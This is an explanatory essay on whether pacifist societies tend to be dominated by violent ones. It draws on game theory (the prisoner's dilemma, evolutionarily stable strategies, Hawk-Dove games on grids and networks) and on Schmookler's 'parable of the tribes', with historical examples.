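# Are pacifist societies likely to be dominated by violent ones?

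## What would it mean for a peaceful society to be dominated?

Pacifism is a commitment to seeking peace without war or, in its stricter forms, without any violence. A familiar objection is that pacifist societies lose out to non-pacifist ones, so violence spreads whether or not most people want it. *An argument against pacifism*, by Federal Union, a British group that campaigns for federal government between nations, puts this in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calling pacifism "not an evolutionary stable strategy". One reply is that some people would accept defeat rather than fight. Absolute pacifists may hold that it is better to be killed than to kill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism*. Tolstoy taught that the only way to be delivered from violence was to endure it without resistance.

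Both answers can be right at once. Much depends on what counts as pacifism and what counts as losing.

### Three positions called pacifism

Pacifism in the strict sense means refusing all violence, even in defence of one's own life, and it raises the question of domination in its hardest form. Some people refuse war but would fight off a burglar or call the police, a position philosophers call anti-warism. The word "pacifist" is sometimes also used for people who refuse only to attack first. That would include a country with a large army and no intention of attacking its neighbours, though "armed non-aggression" is a clearer name for its policy.

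The objection is strongest against strict pacifism. A society that refuses all violence cannot use force to make an attack harder, whether the attackers are an army or a dozen men with clubs. It can still resist through strikes, boycotts and refusal to obey, and most pacifists favour active resistance of this kind over submission. A society that refuses war but keeps a police force can handle the men with clubs. It is vulnerable to attackers who are too numerous or too well organised for police work, but the line between policing and war is hard to draw, since a police force big enough to hold a frontier is effectively an army. A society that practises armed non-aggression gives up only the gains of conquest. The remaining objection is that a neighbour that does conquer may in time become too strong for any defence.

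Pacifists also differ in their reasons. Principled pacifists think violence is wrong whatever its results. Contingent pacifists think violence could be justified in theory, but that the circumstances that would justify it do not arise in the real world. Evidence that peaceful societies do not survive would count against the contingent view, which rests on judgments about what violence achieves, but not against the principled view. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros rejects both views in *On Pacifism* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), with arguments that do not depend on which societies survive. Against principled pacifism, Tadros argues that a person who could save millions by harming their would-be killer may surely do so. Against contingent pacifism, Tadros doubts that anyone can be confident that circumstances justifying violence will never arise, for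 instance when a terrorist organisation is about to acquire a nuclear weapon.

Many pacifists, such as the Amish, have lived as minorities inside armed states, and critics say they free ride on the protection of other people's soldiers. Their survival is weak evidence that a whole society of pacifists could survive without an armed state protecting it.

### Four ways to lose

Domination can mean any of four fates, and each takes something different from a society.

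| Fate | What the society loses | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Its people | Nothing |
| Subjection | Self-government | People, land, customs |
| Displacement | Its land | People, self-government, customs |
| Conversion | Its customs | People, land, self-government |

Suppose two peoples live on the same river. The Lowlanders have a strict rule against killing, and the Highlanders live partly by raiding. In one history, the Highlanders conquer the Lowlanders, install a governor and take a tenth of each harvest. The Lowlanders lose their independence, but a century later they still speak their language, settle quarrels in their old councils and kill nobody. In another history, the Lowlanders see the raiders coming, train their sons to fight, hand power to a war chief and drive the Highlanders off. They remain independent, but they have given up their rule against killing.

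The first history counts as a defeat if we ask whether peaceful *peoples* lose, and the second does if we ask whether peaceful *ways* disappear. Conquest without further fighting might even be called peace, but Rousseau compared that kind of peace to that of Ulysses and his comrades in the Cyclops' cave, waiting their turn to be eaten.

The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler, whose "parable of the tribes" is a general argument that power spreads among competing societies, lists four possible outcomes in an essay on OpEdNews: destruction, absorption and transformation, withdrawal, and imitation. He counts absorption and transformation as one outcome, but his book *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) gives grounds for separating them. There he observes that conquest among modern societies has usually changed the culture of the conquered rather little, and cites the Soviet Union's European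 satellites. This is less reassuring for pacifists, because Schmookler expects conquest to transform the losers most where the victors won because of a cultural difference that affects power, and willingness to fight is surely such a difference.

A society can also suffer several of these fates at once. The historical theorist Peter Turchin writes in *Of course war is evil* that Nazi Germany planned to execute all Jews, Communists and potential leaders in the Soviet Union, destroy Russian culture, and put the remaining population to work on plantations under German masters.

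### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe a conflict with a payoff table, which shows what each side earns (its payoff) for every pair of strategies the two sides can choose. Here, two neighbouring societies each choose whether to keep the peace or attack. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the society choosing the row.

| | Neighbour keeps the peace | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
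| **Keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking earns a society 4 instead of 3 if its neighbour keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if its neighbour attacks. Attacking is better either way, so two societies that each look after their own payoff will both attack and earn 1, when both could have earned 3 by keeping the peace.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The payoffs can be any numbers that keep the same order: the temptation to attack a peaceful partner (T) exceeds the reward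 for mutual peace (R), which exceeds the punishment for mutual attack (P), which exceeds the payoff for staying peaceful when attacked (S). Whether real conflicts have that order is an empirical question. Where fighting is worse than giving way, S exceeds P and the game becomes Hawk-Dove, which has a different solution.

Repetition changes the reasoning because a player can respond to an attack in later rounds. Suppose that after each round the chance of another is *p*, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, and that the neighbour keeps the peace until someone attacks it and then attacks in every later round. Keeping the peace earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Attacking earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the peace earns more whenever *p* is above one third. If both sides know which round is the last,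 each will attack in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real players seldom reason that way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games with no known end until the last few rounds.

The calculation depends on the neighbour's threat to retaliate. Against a pacifist society that never fights back, an attacker earns 4 in every round, so no value of *p* makes peace the better choice. The calculation also depends on the victim surviving the first attack, because otherwise there is no second round.

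### Selection, invasion and stability

In evolutionary game theory, strategies spread or shrink according to their payoffs, without any assumption that players calculate which strategy is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the simplest version, in which players meet at random in a very large population. A strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff.

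If 90 per cent of the players in the table above are peaceful and 10 per cent are attackers, a peaceful player earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average, and an attacker earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The average over everyone is 2.8, so the attackers' share rises from 10 per cent to 10 × 3.7/2.8, or about 13 per cent. It keeps rising until hardly any peaceful players remain. The average payoff falls from 2.8 towards 1, so everyone ends up poorer even if nobody wanted that result.

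The same equation also describes strategies that spread by imitation instead of genetic inheritance. Each person compares themselves with someone picked at random and, if that person did better, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In this cultural model, the payoff has to be something that people want more of and an observer can compare between them, such as land or money. The payoff then measures how fast a way of life spreads. People who would rather lose land than kill may think the payoff table measures the wrong thing, but their way of life may still become less common.

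A strategy *invades* when it spreads from rarity in a population where nearly everyone does something else. The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade it. Let E(S, T) stand for what strategy S earns against strategy T. S is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative T one of these conditions holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S): against the established strategy, newcomers do worse than the established strategy does.
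2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T): newcomers do equally well against the established strategy, but the established strategy does better against newcomers than newcomers do against one another.

In the table, attacking meets the first condition, since 1 is more than 0. Keeping the peace fails both, since a lone attacker among peaceful players earns 4 while they earn 3. The second condition deals with ties. Suppose everyone earns 1, except that two newcomers who meet earn 2 each. A single newcomer does no better than anyone else, but newcomers may still become more common by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Once there are enough of them to meet each other, they take over.

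Federal Union's claim that pacifism is not an ESS is therefore easy to accept for a game like this one, but it shows only that at least one rival can get a foothold. Whether the rival then takes over depends on the rest of the set-up. Martin Nowak and Robert May had players on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma with only their immediate neighbours. With payoffs of T = 2.8, R = 1.1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, defectors, who correspond to the attackers here, filled the grid within a few generations. With only T changed, to 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, although defection was still the better move in any single encounter.

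### Individuals and groups

Selection can act on groups as well as individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* opens with a herd of deer in which the faster ones escape predators and leave more fawns. The herd's average speed increases, but selection has acted on individual deer. In group selection, a trait becomes more common because groups that have it survive or multiply more than groups that lack it.

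Fighting for one's group is the standard example of behaviour that can help the group while reducing the fighter's own chances of having children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* explains that biologists call an act altruistic if it raises another's expected number of offspring and lowers the actor's own. Suppose half of a tribe fights in its defence and one fighter in ten dies. Fighters fall from 50 per cent of the tribe to about 47. If children take after their parents, fighters will become scarcer with each such war. Yet if neighbouring tribes without fighters lose their land and starve, fighters may become more common in the region as a whole. Darwin described both effects in 1871, writing that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but that a tribe with many such men would beat other tribes.

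So a result about individuals does not automatically apply to societies. The claim that violent societies prevail depends on societies having lasting differences in their customs and expanding, splitting or being imitated at different rates. The simple equation also fits societies less well than it fits players in a large population, because societies are few and face the same neighbours for generations.

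### Prediction, explanation and advice

"Violence wins" may be a prediction that pacifist societies will fall to violent neighbours, or advice to arm. It may also be a historical explanation, that armies and empires are common because peoples who had them beat those who did not.

If excavations showed that raiders had displaced peaceful farmers across a whole continent, that would help explain who lives there now. It would support a prediction only if conquest were still as advantageous as it was then, which excavations cannot show. A model can show how violence might have spread, but a modeller can produce nearly any outcome by adjusting the starting conditions and the rules of change. Archaeologists and historians therefore have to find out whether violence did spread that way.

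Advising a society requires judging what is worth having, and we can't learn that from a record of which societies won. Turchin calls war evil in the same essay where he tries to explain how competition led people to live in large, peaceful societies. People who agree on the facts can also recommend different things. Federal Union starts from the weakness of pacifism and recommends putting nations under a common government. Tadros, writing on the Blog of the APA, thinks pacifism is plainly false but says that preaching it may still have been the best course where people were inclined to too much violence, because "violence is rarely the answer" inspires nobody.

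## Why might one violent society be enough to end peace?

A region may fill up with armies even if nearly everyone in it prefers peace. Schmookler wrote *The Parable of the Tribes* to explain how this could happen without anyone choosing it. He imagines a group of tribes living within reach of one another. They live in peace if all of them choose it. But if one sets out to conquer, its neighbours can't go on as before, however many there are, because a single tribe can "impose upon all the necessity for power".

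He defines power as the ability to get one's way against someone else's will. It depends on a society's numbers, organisation, technology and beliefs as well as its willingness to fight.

### Four outcomes for the peaceful tribes

A conqueror may destroy a neighbour and take its land. Schmookler cites Thucydides' account of Melos, where the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists to settle the island. Or a conqueror may absorb a neighbour and reorganise it. Over about a century in Ceylon, the British cleared much of the forest from the central hills, brought in Tamil labourers from India to work English-owned estates, and put English officials in charge of everything from land ownership to schooling.

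A third tribe may withdraw to a place the conqueror cannot reach or does not want, as some peoples of the Amazon seem to have done. The conqueror then gets the land the tribe left. Schmookler thinks flight gives only temporary safety, because better transport and growing populations eventually bring outsiders to the refuge. Leaving is also much harder for farmers and townspeople than for a small band.

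A fourth tribe may defend itself successfully, but if the attacker's strength comes from a new weapon or better organisation, the defender has to acquire something similar. Japan industrialised after watching European powers divide up much of the rest of Asia.

Schmookler concludes that the "ways of power" spread in all four cases, because conquerors gain land in the first three and a second society organises itself for war in the fourth.

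Peace is less likely to last when there are more tribes, because any of them can start a war of conquest. Suppose that each of twenty tribes has a 1 per cent chance per generation of turning to conquest, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty stay peaceful for one generation is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. The chance that they all stay peaceful for twenty generations is about 2 per cent. Some tribe will therefore almost certainly attempt a conquest eventually. The attempt may still fail, because the attacker has to defeat the other nineteen tribes together or find a way to conquer them one at a time.

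### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four conditions: no higher authority can stop an attacker; the societies are in contact; their ways of life differ, and some bring more power than others; and there is enough time for these differences to have an effect.

Schmookler thinks that farming created these conditions, beginning about ten thousand years ago. Hunter-gatherers lived on what nature supplied, so their bands stayed small and fairly similar. Farming peoples could keep growing until they met one another. A growing people then had to choose between going hungry within its borders and invading its neighbours, and some were bound to invade. He considers it just as important that farming let societies become much more varied, because selection has little effect among societies that are nearly alike.

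One objection is that societies in New Guinea fought chronic wars without having cities or empires. Schmookler, in *Better Human Story # 5* (2017), grants that such societies are not civilised in the usual sense. But his book dates civilisation from the domestication of plants and animals, and the New Guinea highlanders were gardeners, so they are among the peoples he would expect to fight. Evidence of frequent war among foragers would be a stronger objection to his history. It would weaken the parable less, because the parable could apply to foragers too, as long as some bands were much stronger than others.

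The argument also depends on the assumption that peaceful societies are weaker. Schmookler writes that "the warlike may eliminate the pacifistic," and he also expects peoples with iron to displace those with only copper, and peoples with horses to displace those without. But iron and horses are as useful to a defender as to an attacker, so their spread does not show that aggression is an advantage. A rich, populous country that never attacks anyone may be more powerful than a poor one that lives by raiding. The assumption is much more likely to hold for strict pacifists, who will not use their iron or horses even to defend themselves.

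### Selection without ambition

Schmookler assumes only that people are capable of aggression in some circumstances. He does not think that most people, or even most rulers, care about power above everything else. He compares the process to how a species of British moth darkened. When coal dust blackened the landscape, predators caught more of the pale moths, and over many generations the species turned dark. Being dark helped the moths survive, but it did not become their goal or change how they flew or what they ate. Similarly, most people in most centuries may have been busy with their crops, families and gods while conquest gradually determined whose customs survived.

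Conquest can spread too slowly for people to notice. Suppose that conquerors rule 2 of a region's 100 valleys and that their territory grows by a tenth each generation. After ten generations they rule about 5 valleys, and almost all of the region is still at peace. After forty-one generations, or roughly a thousand years, they rule practically all of it. A few centuries of peace among unarmed neighbours are therefore weak evidence against Schmookler's argument, since he says that strong and weak societies can coexist for that long. But his argument holds only if conquests last. Empires also break up, and if they lost territory as fast as they gained it, the conquerors' share would never grow.

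Unlike moths, people can see danger and arm before anyone attacks them, but they can also misjudge it. In his sequel, *Out of Weakness*, Schmookler adds a second source of war, the fear and injured pride that earlier violence leaves behind. If he is right, the fixed 1 per cent chance in the example of the twenty tribes is too low, because a tribe that has suffered one attack may be more likely to launch the next.

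### Darwin, Bagehot and the case that war kills the fittest

Schmookler credits several earlier writers with partial versions of his idea. Darwin came close to it in *The Descent of Man*. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he imagines a clever member of a tribe inventing a new snare or weapon. The others copy it out of self-interest, and if the invention is important enough, the tribe grows, spreads and supplants other tribes. The winning tribe is better armed than its rivals but not necessarily fonder of fighting.

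The English journalist Walter Bagehot applied natural selection to nations in *Physics and Politics* (1872). He argued that the strongest nations tend to prevail, and that in some respects they tend to be the best. He thought early societies needed discipline above all, because a loosely organised people would lose to an obedient one. Schmookler accepts much of this mechanism but doesn't share Bagehot's praise for the winners. He writes that what prevails "may not be what best meets the needs of mankind".

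Other biologists thought war selected in the opposite direction. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, argued in *The Blood of the Nation* (1902) that armies take the strongest young men and get many of them killed, leaving the men recruiters rejected to father the next generation. His Stanford colleague Vernon Kellogg made a similar case from French records of recruits' height and health. Both men wrote as eugenicists, and the records cannot support their conclusion, because height and health also depend on food and disease.

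Even if Jordan and Kellogg had been right, they would not have refuted Bagehot. A country can lose its strongest men and still win the war, and its customs then spread with its borders. Formal models of conflict between groups count both the losses within a group and its gains from victory.

Kellogg went to occupied Belgium during the First World War as a pacifist to help with food relief, where he dined with German officers who defended the war as natural selection among nations. In *Headquarters Nights* (1917) he described how their talk persuaded him that only force would stop them, and he came to favour the fourth of Schmookler's outcomes.

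### Could anything count against the parable?

Jack Miles, the editor who sponsored Schmookler's book at the University of California Press, wrote in a comment on Schmookler's *Better Human Story # 5* that confirmations of the parable are "hard to avoid". He meant this as praise, but it is also a reason for suspicion. If destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation all count as confirmations, it is not obvious what outcome would count against the parable.

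The Mongols conquered China and then took up Chinese ways, so the conquered way of life seems to have won. Schmookler answers this in two ways. First, the Mongols were strong. Their mounted archers were as good as any soldiers in the world, and they attacked when China was divided. Second, they had no way of their own to run a large farming country. When they took Peking in 1215 they burned it, and the historian René Grousset, whom Schmookler quotes, thought they did so because they could think of nothing else to do with a city. Schmookler says true conquest is a matter of "controlling the peace", and to profit from China the Mongols had to govern it as the Chinese did.

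That account is plausible, but it changes the meaning of "power" halfway through. If power means the ability to win wars, the Mongols had it, and their way of life should have replaced the Chinese one. If it means whatever lets a culture outlast its rivals, then the more powerful culture prevails by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

The theory can be tested if power is measured independently of who won. A historian could estimate each society's soldiers, weapons and wealth before a contest, then check whose customs had become more common some centuries after it. A region that met all four of Schmookler's conditions, but where peaceful customs spread or did not decline, would be evidence against his theory.

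Brian Thomas, who reviewed Schmookler's book for the magazine *Worldview*, thought that Gandhi had already refuted it. In their exchange of letters, *Tribal Conflict* (Schmookler and Thomas, 1984), Schmookler replied that Gandhi had faced perhaps the most humane of the empires, at a time when two world wars had weakened it, and that nobody knows how many Gandhis disappeared into the Soviet camps. Thomas answered that a counterexample does not have to work everywhere. He is right if the claim is that only coercion can ever stop coercion. But the book also makes a more modest claim, that selection for power has been one very important influence on history among others, and a single case does little to weaken that. Indian independence is also an ambiguous example, because the state that Gandhi's movement won without an army has always had one.

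Schmookler's best evidence is that small communities ended up under centralised, oppressive states in each of six places where civilisation arose more or less independently: Mesopotamia, Egypt, China, India, Mesoamerica and coastal Peru. He presents it in *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about ‘The Parable of the Tribes’* (Australopithecus, Schmookler and Manes, 1985), a collection of letters and articles from a radical environmentalist paper, where he debates anarchists who thought the source of the trouble was centralised states rather than the lack of a common authority.

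Six cases are much better than one, but all six are places where states arose. A fair count would also include places where small communities lived beside each other for thousands of years without forming states. As Schmookler acknowledges in the book, the spread of large, well-organised societies also does not prove that war was the cause, because such societies are better at many things besides war.

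### Does arming for defence make a society like its attacker?

Schmookler writes that under the rule of power "even self-defense becomes a kind of surrender". Archaeologists and historians have described examples of this. As the first Mesopotamian cities grew stronger and more aggressive, people in the surrounding areas gathered into larger settlements and developed similar organisations. Centuries of confrontation with Rome led the many small peoples along the Rhine and upper Danube to combine into the federations of the Franks and the Alamanni.

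In these examples the defenders copied the attacker's means. Defenders sometimes adopt the attacker's aims too, but not always. Japan armed itself against European empires and then built its own, while Switzerland has kept an army for the past two centuries without trying to conquer anyone. Strict pacifists, though, would consider even the Swiss army a surrender of the kind Schmookler describes.

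Christoph Manes, one of the anarchists in the *Earth First!* debate, argued that defenders need not even organise themselves as the attacker does. He cited the Vikings of Iceland, who in his account held off feudal Europe for five centuries without a king, a general or a standing army, and the American Indians, who resisted for about as long. Both cases are weaker than he suggested. Iceland's commonwealth lasted from about 930 until the 1260s, closer to three centuries than five. The North Atlantic protected it, so it barely met the condition of close contact. It ended when the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king after decades of fighting among their chieftains. Manes concedes that the American Indians faced an enemy too strong to stop.

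Manes made a better argument about alliances, in which he imagined free communities that all know where centralised power leads. When one began to build up such power, the others would join forces to stop it early, then go home with their own ways of life intact. He accepted that this would mean bloodshed, so strict pacifists could not take part, but it would give everyone else a way to escape Schmookler's four outcomes.

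Schmookler recognised the plan as collective security, in which societies promise to defend one another, but he doubted that they would volunteer to help when one was attacked. Machiavelli had observed that distant powers treat an attack as no concern of theirs until it reaches them. The members of the League of Nations had promised to defend one another, but they failed to save Abyssinia from Mussolini in the 1930s. Schmookler therefore preferred a limited central government for small communities. But he thought that collective security backed by a small peacekeeping force might be the best arrangement available among nations, so long as even the strongest country was weak compared with all the others together.

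One violent society is enough to end peace in the sense that its neighbours must respond to it, but it can conquer them only if it can fight them separately or is stronger than all of them combined.

### When the conquered keep their customs

Schmookler's admission that conquest often changes the conquered rather little rests on more examples than the Soviet Union's satellites in Europe. Schmookler writes that the Persian Empire permitted and even supported local institutions. The Romans did what they needed to stay in control and otherwise found tolerance advantageous. The Incas left much of village life alone, as did the Spaniards who overthrew them and kept many native rulers in lower posts.

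He gives two reasons. The first is that tolerant rulers face less resistance, because people fight hardest against a ruler who attacks their way of life. Machiavelli thought Florence could have ruled all of Tuscany if it had treated its neighbours more gently. The second is that customs are hard to change, since parents pass on what they learned from their own parents, often without meaning to. Schmookler notes that the Jews kept a distinct culture for two thousand years without a homeland, despite repeated persecution and massacre.

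Schmookler argues first that a conqueror who knows a much more productive way to run a country has a reason to impose it, as the British did in Ceylon. He adds that a much more powerful conqueror is also likely to stay long enough to complete the change. Second, he argues that a weak society that survives one conquest unchanged can be conquered again, so someone will eventually transform it.

The first answer is convincing, but Schmookler's own account of Peru makes the second less so. Village life there outlasted the Incas and the Spanish conquest. According to the anthropologist Julian Steward, on whom Schmookler relies, cash crops and wage labour eventually broke it up. A ruler who only wants tribute has little reason to change the people who pay it, so a series of such rulers may change them no more than one did.

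So the parable is a better reason to expect conquerors to govern most of the land than to expect everyone on it to become warlike. That difference matters a lot to groups that would rather lose their independence than kill. Conquest still does harm, though. Schmookler, following the anthropologist Robert Redfield, adds that it turns independent villagers into peasants who look up to a ruling class, even where their festivals and farming methods stay the same. Some rulers also want soldiers as well as tribute, the one demand a pacifist people cannot meet without giving up the custom it most wants to keep.

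## Can a population that never fights keep out those who do?

Schmookler's parable starts with one aggressor among peaceful tribes. Aggression works well at first because every neighbour is an easy target. As it spreads, aggressors meet one another more often and get hurt. Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to calculate how common aggression eventually becomes.

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals fight so gently. The game grew out of that question, which is almost the opposite of Schmookler's. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that restraint helps the species survive. Maynard Smith and Price thought that selection between groups was seldom strong enough to produce such restraint, so they looked for an advantage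 to the individual animal.

The 1973 paper "The Logic of Animal Conflict" simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win was worth 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and a quick finish earned up to 20. "Mouse" never used dangerous tactics and fled from any opponent that did. "Hawk" attacked until it was badly hurt or its opponent fled. Mice averaged 29 points against each other, but a Hawk averaged 80 against Mice. Hawks averaged a loss of 19.5 points against each other, while a Mouse averaged a gain of 19.5 against Hawks. So a few of either type could invade a population of the other. None of the other strategies could beat one that fought back only when attacked.

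### The game with two strategies

The textbook version keeps only the two extremes and renames the Mouse a Dove. Two players contest a prize worth V. Two Doves share it. A Dove that meets a Hawk retreats unhurt, and the Hawk takes the whole prize. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that reduces its payoff by C, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. The table gives the payoffs to the player choosing the row, with numbers for V = 4 and C = 10.

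| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

*Evolution and Theory of Games*, in the London Review of Books, describes the model's Doves as still fighting "in ritual form". A Dove society could bargain hard or make a show of anger, as long as it backed down before anyone got hurt.

A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while they earn 2, so Hawks invade. A lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while they earn −3, so Doves invade too. To find out where the population settles, let *p* be the share of Hawks and suppose that players meet at random:

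- A Hawk earns *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V on average.
- A Dove earns (1 − *p*)V/2 on average.
- The Hawk's lead over the Dove is therefore (V − *p*C)/2.

The growth rule used earlier divides each payoff by the average, which makes no sense when payoffs can be negative. The usual alternative is that a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff. Since the average includes the Hawks themselves, their lead over the average is only (1 − *p*) times their lead over the Doves. This gives

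rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(V − *p*C)/2.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes change slow when either type is rare, and V − *p*C sets its direction. Hawks increase while *p* is below V/C and decrease while it is above, so every population that starts with some of each type ends up with a hawk share of V/C, here 40 per cent.

| Share of Hawks | A Hawk earns | A Dove earns | Average over everyone |
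|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.93 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 70% | −0.90 | 0.60 | −0.45 |

A population of only Doves cannot keep Hawks out in this game. Doves still make up 60 per cent of the population once the mix settles, because running away is better than fighting when there are enough Hawks.

The average payoff has also fallen, from 2 when all were Doves to 1.2 for Hawks and Doves alike. Somebody still wins every prize, so the whole loss comes from injuries. Hawks meet Hawks in 16 per cent of contests, and each of those fights takes 10 from the loser's payoff, an average loss of 0.8 per player per contest. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) makes the same point about this family of games, in which the stable mixture always earns less than a population of cooperators would.

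"Forty per cent Hawks" can mean that 40% of players always fight and the rest never do, or that every player fights 40% of the time. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) allows for both by tracking pure Hawks, pure Doves and players who mix the two strategies. In a large population with random meetings, the payoffs are the same either way. The difference still matters greatly for pacifism, because only the first population has members who never fight, and they are its majority.

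### How much is the prize worth?

If V is greater than C, then V − *p*C is positive at every value of *p*, and Hawks increase until no Doves are left. The same happens when V equals C, though the last Doves disappear very slowly. With V = 12 and C = 10, a Hawk earns 1 against another Hawk, while a Dove earns 0. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up with 1 when they could have had 6 as Doves.

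Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, simulated a case where the prize (12) exceeded the cost of injury (equivalent to C = 8). Of the 10,000 players, 9,200 started as Doves, and the rest were Hawks or members of several cliques who were peaceful towards their own clique but fought everyone else. The Doves died out in fifteen of the sixteen runs. They survived in the run where the population ignored any difference in payoff smaller than half the average, so the Doves' losses mostly did not count.

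A more valuable prize can leave everybody worse off, even while Doves survive. If V doubles from 4 to 8 and C stays at 10, the Hawks' share rises to 80 per cent and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.8. More dangerous fighting leaves everybody better off. If V stays at 4 and C doubles to 20, the Hawks' share falls to 20 per cent and the average payoff rises to 1.6.

That second result depends on both fighters facing the same risk, so it is not a general argument for terrible weapons. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if each dangerous blow had a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, instead of 10 per cent, Hawk would become an evolutionarily stable strategy. Whoever struck first would usually win unharmed, so waiting to see what the opponent did would be a mistake.

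### When players meet only their neighbours

Societies mostly fight their neighbours. Suppose the players occupy the squares of a large grid, and each plays its eight neighbours. Each player then copies whoever had the highest average payoff among itself and those eight, and all players do this at the same time.

With V = 4 and C = 10, a lone Hawk earns 4, and all eight of its neighbours copy it, making a block of nine Hawks. The Hawk in the middle now fights only Hawks and earns −3. The corner Hawks earn the most of the nine, an average of 1.375, but each of the eight outer Hawks has a Dove neighbour earning at least 1.5, so all eight turn back into Doves. The one in the middle has only Hawks to copy, so it remains a Hawk, and the cycle begins again. The Hawks never occupy more than nine squares, although they would have reached 40 per cent of a population whose members met at random.

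Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli studied the game on a grid in 1996, using this copying rule. Doves in that study were often more common than the random-meeting equation predicts, according to *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* by Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini. But in 2004 Doebeli and Christoph Hauert found that contests between neighbours generally left fewer Doves than random meetings did, except when the prize was small compared with the injury.

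Hauert explains on his simulation site, EvoLudo, that the best move in the Hawk-Dove game is the opposite of what one's neighbours do. Each type does well inside a cluster of the other, so the Doves end up in thin, branching threads, where almost every Dove has Hawks next to it. In the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, by contrast, cooperators survive in compact clusters, where most of them touch only each other.

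The two results differ because the players learned differently. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, point out that players in the 1996 model always copied their best neighbour. In the 2004 model, they copied a more successful neighbour only some of the time, as in the earlier model of imitation. Tomassini and colleagues found that the effect on Doves varied with the copying rule, although Hauert describes the harm to them as very robust. They simulated 2,500 players on a grid and on several irregular networks, using three copying rules. Copying a more successful neighbour only some of the time reduced the number of Doves. Always copying the best neighbour increased it, at least when everyone updated at once. Under the third rule, in which players were more likely to adopt strategies with higher payoffs, the grid helped Doves when the prize was small and hurt them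 when it was large.

Doves can even keep Hawks out completely. In one standard model, a player dies at random and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with slightly better odds for those with higher payoffs. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) gives the condition for Doves to prevail when each player has *k* neighbours: C/V must be greater than *k*(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). In the running example C/V is 2.5, so Doves can keep Hawks out when each player has three neighbours (where the threshold is 1.5) or four (2.4), but not five (3.3). Having fewer neighbours helps Doves because a Hawk's offspring settle next to it, and when there are only a few places to settle, Hawks soon have to fight their own relatives.

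Pacifism is not an evolutionarily stable strategy in large populations that mix freely, but it sometimes is in sparse ones where fighting does serious harm. However, having few neighbours does not always favour peace. The strategy of defending what you hold and giving way over what others hold is stable in the random-meeting game when C exceeds V, but *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) reports that both Hawks and Doves can invade a population of players using it if each player has few enough neighbours.

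In *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (2025), individuals drift towards places with better payoffs, and a population with evenly spread Hawks can break up into regions with different proportions of them. Peaceful and violent districts could therefore form even though the same rules apply everywhere.

### When many players want the same thing

More than two societies may compete for the same fertile valley. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to groups of N players. If all the players are Doves, they share the prize equally. If any player is a Hawk, the Doves leave with nothing, and the Hawks fight until one wins the prize and the rest are injured.

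Doves survive in this version if C is greater than V/(N − 1). This condition is easier to meet in larger groups because a Hawk is more likely to meet other Hawks there and more Hawks get hurt. With a prize of 4 and groups of five, the harm from injury, C, only has to exceed 1. With V = 4 and C = 10, Hawks settle at about 15 per cent of the population in groups of five, compared with 40 per cent in pairs.

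Doves are still the majority, but Hawks take most of the prizes. With Hawks at 15 per cent of the population, about 55 per cent of the groups of five contain at least one Hawk, and Doves in those groups get nothing. The average payoff is about 0.42, roughly half of the 0.8 that each player would get if everyone were a Dove.

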